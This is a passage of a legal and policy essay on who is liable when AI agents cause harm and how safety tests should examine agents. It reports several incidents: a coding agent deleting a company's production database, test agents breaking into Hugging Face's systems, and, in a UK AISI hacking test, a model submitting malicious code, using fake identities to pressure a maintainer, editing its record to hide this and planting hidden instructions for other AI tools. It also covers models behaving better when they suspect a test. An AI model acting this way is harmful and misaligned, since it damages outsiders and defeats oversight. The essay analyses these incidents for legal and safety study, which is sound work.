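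The Act covers only some hosted software. If the company ran the booking system entirely on its own servers and salons used it through a browser, the Act would generally not apply, although the product liability directive would treat the system as a product. The Act does cover remote processing that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as when an app on the salon's computer relies on the company's server. It also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

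### Classing an output by what happens next

In the salon example, the consequences of the same line depend on whether someone reads it, runs it or sells it. A general rule could class outputs by what happens to them next. The law on statements would apply when a person reads the output and decides what to do, and the law on products and careless operation when a machine runs it. Courts already do something similar. Judge Cason considered how one reader could understand ChatGPT's summary, and the Third Circuit asks how people use a file before deciding whether the First Amendment covers it.

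The same output can be treated as text for a person to read or as code for a machine to run. For example, a chatbot may tell a user to type a command that deletes temporary files. The command is advice if the user reads and considers it, but an agent with access to the same computer could run it immediately.

Software can also act on ordinary prose. Suppose a bookshop's ordering agent had read Google's overview about the German publisher and removed the publisher from the shop's list of suppliers. The publisher would have lost the same sales as if a human buyer had believed the claims. But a defamation claim in Delaware requires a third party who understands the damaging meaning, and if only the agent had read the overview, there might be no such person. The overview also wouldn't become a defective program just because software read it. The bookshop's decision to let an agent drop suppliers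 without asking anyone would deserve at least as much attention as Google's mistake.

A provider could object that it has to generate the output before anyone knows how it will be used. The coding assistant may be unable to distinguish a student from a programmer at a software company, and a customer can switch off human review a week after signing up. A developer of open weights knows even less because it never sees the prompts.

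This matters less for liability than it may seem, because a court decides after the harm and can find out what happened. The law often makes responsibility depend on later events that a company could have foreseen. Under the EU directive, judges must consider a product's foreseeable uses, and a company can easily foresee that people will run code from a coding assistant. Providers can also sometimes tell in advance that software will probably act on a reply, because the request includes a list of tools or comes from a coding agent that installs its own changes.

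A more serious difficulty is deciding when a person has really intervened. If human review moved responsibility away from the provider, companies would have a reason to employ someone to approve every change without reading it. A court would have to ask whether the reviewer had the time and knowledge to notice the problem and the power to stop it.

The provider's objection is strongest against duties that it must fulfil before the model generates anything, such as training the model to avoid insecure code. At that stage the provider can only consider what people are likely to do, and it would be sensible to assume that someone will run any code the model writes. For the surname search, this would add very little work, because the safe version is also one line long and is the one the student should learn.

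## Tool calls as actions, and whose actions they are

In law, an action is conduct that a court can attribute to a person, meaning a human being or an organisation such as a company. Many rules also depend on that person's state of mind. The law can therefore treat the same movement of a car in different ways. If a driver has her first ever seizure and her foot hits the accelerator, most courts would say that she did not act, because the movement did not come from her will. If she accelerates by choice but misjudges the distance, she has acted carelessly. If she aims at a pedestrian, she has committed a serious crime.

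A tool call can have the same effect as an action once a harness carries it out, but it has no obvious actor. If an employee of the accounting firm had deleted the wrong storage volume, the cloud company would have received much the same request with the same access key, and a court could have asked what the employee knew and how careful she was. When the agent deleted the ledgers, nobody at the firm or the provider had chosen to delete them. The model selected the volume, but it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

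### Acting through a tool

The simplest solution is to treat the agent as equipment. Someone who throws a brick through a window has broken the window, and likewise the firm deleted the ledgers with a piece of software. This works well when the result is roughly what the deployer asked for, but it is strained when the agent takes a step that nobody mentioned, because the deployer did not choose that step the way a thrower chooses a window.

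In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit took this approach in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. It was the first federal appeals court to consider AI agents under hacking law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity refused to make the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

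Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A company suing under it must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without or beyond authorization and obtained information. The company must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

On March 9, 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. According to FindLaw, she based her decision on the fact that Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's Assistant, even though shoppers had let it into their password-protected accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, an earlier case about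 a company that used its customers' Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold during the appeal.

On August 4 the appeals court lifted it. The Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They then had to decide who was using the tool. When a shopper asks the Assistant to find something, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The shopper's own browser sends every request to Amazon. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so the judges concluded that only the shopper had accessed the store.

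The instructions from Perplexity's servers work much like tool calls, with the browser as part of the harness. The court therefore located the access where the software carried out the instructions, not where the model generated them. If Perplexity ran the browser in its own data centre, Perplexity could be the one accessing Amazon, even though the shopper might notice no difference. Ropes & Gray tells developers that they are less likely to face trouble under hacking law if the user's device remains the point of contact. A provider could follow this advice without making its agent any safer.

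Amazon also sued under a broader California law, which covers causing unauthorized access as well as gaining it. The judges rejected this claim for the same reason, but that reason is harder to accept here because Perplexity's servers determine where the browser goes next, which looks a lot like causing the access.

The judges worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges for using an AI browser. But under the judges' own reading, the shopper is the person who accesses Amazon. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring the same claims against Perplexity's users.

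The case has therefore not settled whether a user's permission makes an agent's access lawful. Judge Chesney thought the user's permission was not enough without Amazon's. The appeals court decided whose access it was, and did not need to decide whether the shopper's consent could override Amazon's objection. It also left open tort claims and Amazon's ability to enforce its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) describes a September 21 amended complaint that accuses Perplexity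 of making a claim to the appeals court that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon's directly, the August ruling would lose its factual basis.

The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and telling users that unauthorized agents breach Amazon's conditions of use. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

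### Agents in the older sense

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under that person's control. When an art dealer bids for a collector, for example, the collector has to pay for any painting the dealer buys with the collector's authority. Employers also have to compensate anyone their employees injure in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Applied to AI, this rule would make the accounting firm responsible for the deletion, because it had given the agent the job of freeing up space.

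The main obstacle is that agency law presumes an agent is a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American law, classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A model cannot take on a legal duty of loyalty, and nobody can sue it for exceeding its authority. An employer's liability also normally depends on the employee having committed a wrong. If the model that deleted the ledgers cannot commit a wrong, the firm is not liable under this rule.

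Judges could still borrow parts of agency law. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, expects them to ask whether the deployer authorised the agent's conduct. Its example is a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. Under the court's theory, the alleged agent was Workday itself, to which employers had delegated some of their hiring, although the article describes the software as the agent. The theory gives rejected applicants a way to sue the vendor, but does not make a program a legal agent.

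If courts extended the employer's rule to software, they would have to decide what counts as part of an agent's job. A delivery company is usually not liable when a driver takes the van to rob a bank. The accounting firm's agent was surely doing its job when it deleted a volume to free up space. The answer would be less clear if the agent had broken into another company's servers to store the files.

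### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law has had rules for automated deals since the 1990s. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without a person reviewing it. Under the act, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about the deal. A federal law passed the next year also recognises these contracts if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. If the accounting firm's agent had ordered more storage instead of deleting the ledgers, the firm would very probably have to pay for it.

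These rules are harder to apply when a program makes a deal that no reasonable person would expect. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered 13 trades in which, after a fault at a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading firm's program sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange cancelled the trades, arguing that they were an obvious mistake. A contract can be void if one side knows that the other is mistaken. Because a program has no state of mind, the majority examined that of the programmer who had written the trading firm's software. He had set the extreme price as a fallback and had not known that anyone would trade at it by mistake, so the contracts stood. The one dissenting judge would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

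The majority's method works for software in which someone has entered the price. It would be of little use to a court considering a language model, because nobody at the provider wrote a rule about old storage volumes. Contract law is also of limited use to strangers who never agreed to deal with the agent or its owner.

### Carelessness with permissions

If someone carelessly made the deletion possible, a court may not need to decide whose act it was. A victim who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable loss. With an agent, the careless decision often comes before the tool call, when someone chooses what the software may do without approval.

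In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, Judge Learned Hand described reasonable care as a comparison. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss. Suppose that confirming every deletion would cost the accounting firm $200 a year in staff time. If there is a 1% chance each year that the agent deletes records worth $100,000, the expected loss is $1,000, so the firm should require confirmation. The difficulty is estimating P, which may change whenever the provider updates the model.

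In April 2026 PocketOS, a real company that sells software to car rental businesses, had an accident much like the accounting firm's. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that a coding agent had taken nine seconds to delete the company's production database, the live data its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the deletion to a misinterpretation of a routine task.

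Crane said the agent had found a credential mismatch and fixed it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider (The Verge, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*). The volume also held recent backups. The disruption lasted more than 30 hours and effectively stopped business for some customers, although PocketOS eventually got the data back (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*).

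The Verge advises readers to treat the details with caution because some came from the chatbot, which Crane had asked to explain itself. Such an explanation may be accurate, but it is an output the model generated after the event, so it is much weaker evidence than a log of the tool calls.

Accounts also differ on whether PocketOS knowingly gave the agent its access, which matters for negligence. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says that PocketOS allowed the agent to work on live systems with production-level access. In Crane's version, the agent used a token it had found, and the company had not realised that the token allowed deletions. A court could find PocketOS careless on either account, but Crane's version raises more questions about Railway's conduct. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*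 reports that Crane blamed both the agent and Railway's infrastructure, which wiped the backups along with the database.

PocketOS would struggle to win a lawsuit because its own choices contributed to its loss. Its customers did nothing wrong, but 30 hours of lost rentals is purely financial harm, which American courts often refuse to compensate in negligence cases. The customers would probably do better to rely on their contracts with PocketOS.

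In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, questions whether negligence can work at all for agents that go rogue. He considers the possibility that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. In that case, a company could take every sensible precaution, its agent could still wreck a stranger's business, and the stranger would get no compensation.

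### An intrusion that nobody ordered

In July 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during an internal test of their hacking ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. The models exploited security flaws at both companies to find a solution to the test problem.

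Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, The Record reported. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. OpenAI called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation, according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW.

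Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws on a technical account that OpenAI published in late August. On June 27, weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the agents, but the people on call decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI also disclosed that the agents had entered other outside systems, including those of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

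| | PocketOS | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | PocketOS, with a routine task | OpenAI, with a test problem |
| Who granted access | PocketOS, either deliberately or by leaving a token within the agent's reach | Nobody at Hugging Face |
| Who ran the harness | PocketOS, using Cursor's software | OpenAI |
| Who could have stopped it | PocketOS by limiting access or requiring approval; Cursor or Anthropic with better safeguards; Railway by requiring confirmation or storing backups separately | OpenAI by containing the agents or ending the test after June 27; Hugging Face after detecting the intrusion, as it did |

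Four companies could have prevented the PocketOS deletion, and each can blame the other three. Hugging Face has one obvious defendant, because OpenAI was both provider and deployer, but Hugging Face might still lose a claim under the federal hacking law. If an agent is a tool and the user is the one who gains access, Hugging Face would have to show that someone at OpenAI intentionally accessed its systems. A shopper who sends Perplexity's Assistant to Amazon means to visit Amazon, but nothing in OpenAI's public statements suggests that its staff meant to send the agents to Hugging Face.

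Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that legal experts consider intent a general problem for suits over rogue agents. One of them, law professor Gabriel Weil, warned that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody responsible.

Weil's warning is about what could happen, and Hugging Face may have a reasonable negligence claim, to which the June 27 alert would be central. OpenAI could argue that before the alert it had not expected the agents to leave its systems, but it would have to explain why continuing the test afterwards was reasonable. Stan (2026) notes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that Anthropic's models had also broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems, which will make it harder for any developer to call the next intrusion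 unforeseeable.

### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability would make the argument about the alert unnecessary. In most American states, someone who keeps a tiger has to compensate anyone it injures, however good the cage was, and courts apply a similar rule to blasting. A company that tests hacking agents is like the tiger's owner in that it knows it is keeping something dangerous that would harm strangers if it escaped.

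But courts would have to stretch the current strict liability rule to cover such tests. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits it to activities that are not in common use and that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes care. Stolen credentials are not physical harm, and ordinary office agents are already common. Product liability is another form of strict liability, but in the EU it does not cover purely financial loss or damage to data used for professional purposes.

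Legislators could write a broader rule, but they would have to choose who pays. If deployers pay, a small accounting firm bears the cost of faults in a model it cannot inspect. If providers pay, the firm has less reason to set the model's permissions carefully. A court could divide the loss according to how careful each company had been, but the victim would then have to argue about care again, at least if one company could not pay its share.

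### Judging an agent that has no intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company should not get a lighter duty by replacing a human worker with a program. Because programs lack intentions, Ayres and Balkin want the law to use objective standards. A court could ask whether the program's conduct was reasonable, or presume that the program intended the foreseeable results of its actions. The people and companies that design, deploy or use the program would still be responsible.

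In the accounting firm's case, a court would compare the agent with a competent human administrator. An administrator who deleted a volume of client records without checking its contents would be careless, so the firm would be liable even if its permission settings had been sensible. Ordinary negligence law, by contrast, would examine only the settings and other human choices.

Comparing an agent with a competent person is less useful when agents fail in ways that people do not. A competent administrator would not obey a command hidden in the description of a storage volume, but developers cannot guarantee that current models will ignore one. If courts applied the human standard, even a careful company would be liable every time its agent obeyed such a command, which is close to strict liability. Comparing the agent with other agents instead would excuse any weakness they all shared.

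Presuming intent is also easier to justify in a civil suit, where the penalty is usually money, than in a criminal trial. A court could order OpenAI to pay Hugging Face's costs on the basis of a presumption, but few people would want an OpenAI engineer imprisoned on that basis.

### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions would fail under this rule. The claim failed in British Columbia even without such a rule.

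Under AB 316, the victim still needs a valid claim, such as negligence, and the defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. If the PocketOS dispute went to court in California, PocketOS, Cursor, Anthropic and Railway could keep blaming each other, but none of them could avoid liability by arguing that Claude had acted on its own.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

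Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues would rather prevent agents from acting unlawfully. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes that developers build agents to obey a broad set of laws, even when a user orders them not to. A human assistant ordered to shred evidence may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison. An "AI henchman", the paper's term for an agent that simply does what its user wants, has neither reason to refuse. The danger is greatest in government, where an official could use thousands of obedient agents to do what civil servants would refuse to do.

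One proposal is that the law could impose duties on agents without granting them rights or full legal personhood. An agent that gained unauthorised access would then itself be breaking the law, and a court could find a breach without identifying a human who intended it. Someone else would still have to pay, because the agent has no assets.

This proposal fits the Hugging Face intrusion well. An agent that reliably refused to enter other people's systems without permission would have failed the test problem and harmed nobody. The proposal would have helped PocketOS much less, because the agent's mistake was to delete a volume from the company's own account, which is usually legal.

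The law is also sometimes unclear. In March a federal judge found strong evidence that Perplexity was breaking hacking law, and in August three appeals judges found that it probably was not. A cautious agent would have refused to shop on Amazon all spring, which would have made it less useful to its users. The proposal is easier to defend for clear and serious crimes than for disputes over a website's terms.

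### Lawsuits or new rules

By October 2026 these doctrines had become central to American AI policy, because the Trump administration wanted lawsuits to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety was to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc reports that Bessent and David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new rules. On October 9 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and to fix any harm. Anthropic had just disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing.

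The threat of a lawsuit works only if victims can win. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, supports using liability for this purpose but argues that the law must change before AI companies will have to answer for what their systems do. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, wrote in December that essential gaps remained, especially for the developers of models. For Bessent's policy to work as he described it, Congress or the courts will probably have to close some of these gaps.

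Members of Congress have made other liability proposals besides the AI LEAD Act. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan has released a draft that would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

The senators' bill is close to a negligence rule and seems aimed at intrusions like the one at Hugging Face. A court applying it would have to decide which limits are reasonable in a test of how well a model can hack. The bill would probably not help PocketOS, because the agent there used a valid token and didn't hack anything. Trahan's draft might cover both incidents. But if it made Anthropic pay in full for the PocketOS deletion, the company that left a powerful token within the agent's reach would pay nothing.

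## What safety testing should examine

Liability rules apply after a loss, while safety tests aim to find the danger earlier. But tests can reveal only what the tester examines. Before PocketOS lost its production database, a tester could have spent weeks on Claude Opus 4.6 without learning that the agent could access a token that allowed deletions, because the token was part of one customer's setup and not the model's weights.

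A test result can describe a model's weights, a system, or conduct in use. A test of the weights might show that the model can write a working exploit if a skilled tester coaxes it. A system here means the weights together with a particular harness, tools and permissions, and conduct in use means what a system did while people relied on it. A government worried about biological weapons mainly needs to know about the weights, because every copy has the ability. The accounting firm's clients would have benefited more from a test of the agent with the permissions it actually had.

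### Models and systems in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament briefing on the law's timetable.

A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, sets out the thresholds. The European Commission takes 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model presents systemic risk, which brings heavier duties. Engineers estimate the training operations of a language model as

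C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the higher threshold.

The provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They also have to test the model inside larger systems, with tools and over long sequences of actions, so even the rules for models cover more than the weights.

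Whether the EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk depends mainly on what its provider intends it to do. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, under certain EU product laws. It is also high-risk if its intended use falls within one of the eight areas in Annex III, which include education and the administration of justice. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks continuously and design it to be suitably accurate, robust and secure.

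The two sets of rules take effect at different times. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. An amendment passed this year postponed the duties for most Annex III systems to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*). Systems under the product laws have until August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. In December 2026, the AI Office can demand test results for a large model, but no authority can enforce the high-risk rules against a recruitment agent built on it.

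### Where an agent falls

The Act does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately and often have different providers. If training the model in the accounting firm's agent took more than 10²⁵ operations, the AI company would have to test the model for systemic risks. But freeing up disk space is not an Annex III use, so the high-risk rules would not require anyone to check whether the agent deletes client records. An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk even if it could not delete anything.

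Many agents have no single purpose. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. Gardhouse and colleagues add that a bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. For example, a company could not rely on small print that forbids using its office agent to sort job applications if its advertisements show the agent doing so.

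WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, explains that under the guidelines, an agent that summarises CVs and another that ranks the candidates count as a single system if they work together. Having a manager approve every shortlist does not change the classification, because the system's purpose stays the same. Foreseeable misuse is not in itself part of the intended purpose. A customer that turns an ordinary office agent into a recruitment tool takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help with documents and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such adaptations.

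Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the guidelines bring some clarity but object to the Act's basic approach, which they say is to regulate models and systems as fixed artifacts. They argue that an agent's risks depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, which may change after the sale. They also doubt that "accuracy" means much for many agent tasks. For example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance need, fairness and local policy, so a tester has no list of right answers to check its decisions against.

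The Code of Practice addresses part of this criticism by requiring tests with tools. But the model's provider chooses the tools for those tests, and it cannot know which access key an accounting firm will later store in its harness. The firm knows about the key but is much less able to test the model.

Nannini and colleagues go further and conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts after deployment in ways nobody can trace. They advise providers to start by listing the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. For the accounting firm, this list would have included *delete_volume*, the access key and forty clients' ledgers. Anyone who read it could have seen, without running any tests, that an approval step was needed.

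Enforcement will also take expertise. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, most of whom had other work, and Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for getting the computing power to test large models itself. For now, the Office will probably depend heavily on what companies and outside evaluators report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

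### Thirty days before release

The United States has no comparable law. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is licensing in practice, citing the export letter to Anthropic and OpenAI's agreement to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

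The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in early November that officials would not disclose details of the government's AI tests. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the government tests agents with real tools, or whether it tests models with their safeguards on or off. Testing with the safeguards off shows what a thief who stole the weights could do, while testing with them on shows what a paying customer could do.

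If the government examines a model before release, the provider can still fix or withhold it. But the government cannot examine how the model behaves in use before anyone has used it, and 30 days is short for understanding a surprising result. British investigators took almost three months to publish their analysis of an incident they discovered on July 28.

### The same weights with different results

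A low score may reflect a poor harness. In the programming comparisons that Gertler and colleagues described, models did better when only the harness changed. If those tasks had been computer break-ins, a tester who used only the weaker harness would have underestimated the danger. A failed test shows only that the model did not succeed with the harness, budget and tester's skill available.

Changing the people around an agent can matter as much as changing its software. Gardhouse and colleagues report that Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. Anthropic then improved the model and the oversight tools and added a second AI agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered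 live fish. The comparison between the two offices was not a controlled experiment, but a certificate based on the Anthropic trial would have misled the newspaper.

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that testing a general-purpose model apart from its uses cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, because harms arise from the model and its application together. A tester can evaluate a credit-scoring program by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. General-purpose models are harder to test this way because they have many uses, and benchmark questions often differ from what people ask the models to do.

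This argument is convincing for discrimination in hiring or bad legal advice, but less so for an ability that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Wang and colleagues would accept rules based on a model's technical properties if regulating uses is impractical, if the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen probably meets those conditions, since a regulator that waited to see how people used the model's answers would act too late.

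### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking ability. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which an agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It was therefore testing the models' full ability in its own harness, not the products that customers use.

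Agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the test, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

The most serious run involved a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code, created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the submission in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

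The agents first took unsanctioned actions on July 25, but nobody was monitoring them for such behaviour as they worked. The institute's security team noticed on July 28, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

The test itself contributed to this behavior. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as impossible to solve within its scope. The institute also had not explicitly told agents not to use the internet to deceive people. But agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt is only part of the explanation.

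Safety tests can easily miss rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* in each run, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The attack on the GitHub project occurred in one of Mythos 5's 43 runs. If that was its true rate, there is about a 36% chance that it would not appear in another 43 runs. This calculation assumes independent runs, but Mythos 5's runs were not entirely independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

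### What the model said and what it did

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation for the institute. During long tasks, a harness periodically replaces the accumulated text with a shorter summary. The researchers took one such summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps while another program made up the results of its tool calls. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

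With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

A tester who only asked questions would have learned that Mythos 5 could recognise the harm, and might have passed the model. In the replay, this knowledge did not reliably affect what the model did during a long task. The same weights behaved very differently once the summary contained a direct prohibition, although a 12% attack rate is still alarming for an agent told not to attack.

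Five of the six other models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. For some models, the gap between their answers and their behavior was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, so the size of the gap depends partly on the question.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating that the maintainer was part of the simulation. Its evidence included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning because the faulty inferences always favoured continuing the task. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had too little information about the training to confirm this.

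To see whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
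| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |

The low rates for newer Anthropic models look encouraging, but those models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs. The newer models may behave better in general, or only when they recognise a test. GPT-5.5's rate was zero, but when it held back, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier.

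### When a test is an action

Testing an agent can affect people outside the test because the harness carries out the agent's tool calls, whereas a multiple-choice chemistry exam affects no outsiders. The institute set the goal, ran the harness and left internet access on, so it was in much the same position as a deployer. The maintainer, who had not agreed to take part in an experiment, received the same malicious code that a criminal's agent might have sent.

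The risk exists even when nobody has decided to allow internet access. Anthropic has described four incidents in hacking tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face also began as an internal test.

Testers could avoid harming people outside the test by inventing every tool result, as Järviniemi and colleagues did, but a model may notice. In 89% of runs across the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so the researchers left it out of the replay. The figure was 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and under 10% for the other models. A model that recognises a simulation may do things there that it would not do to a real person.

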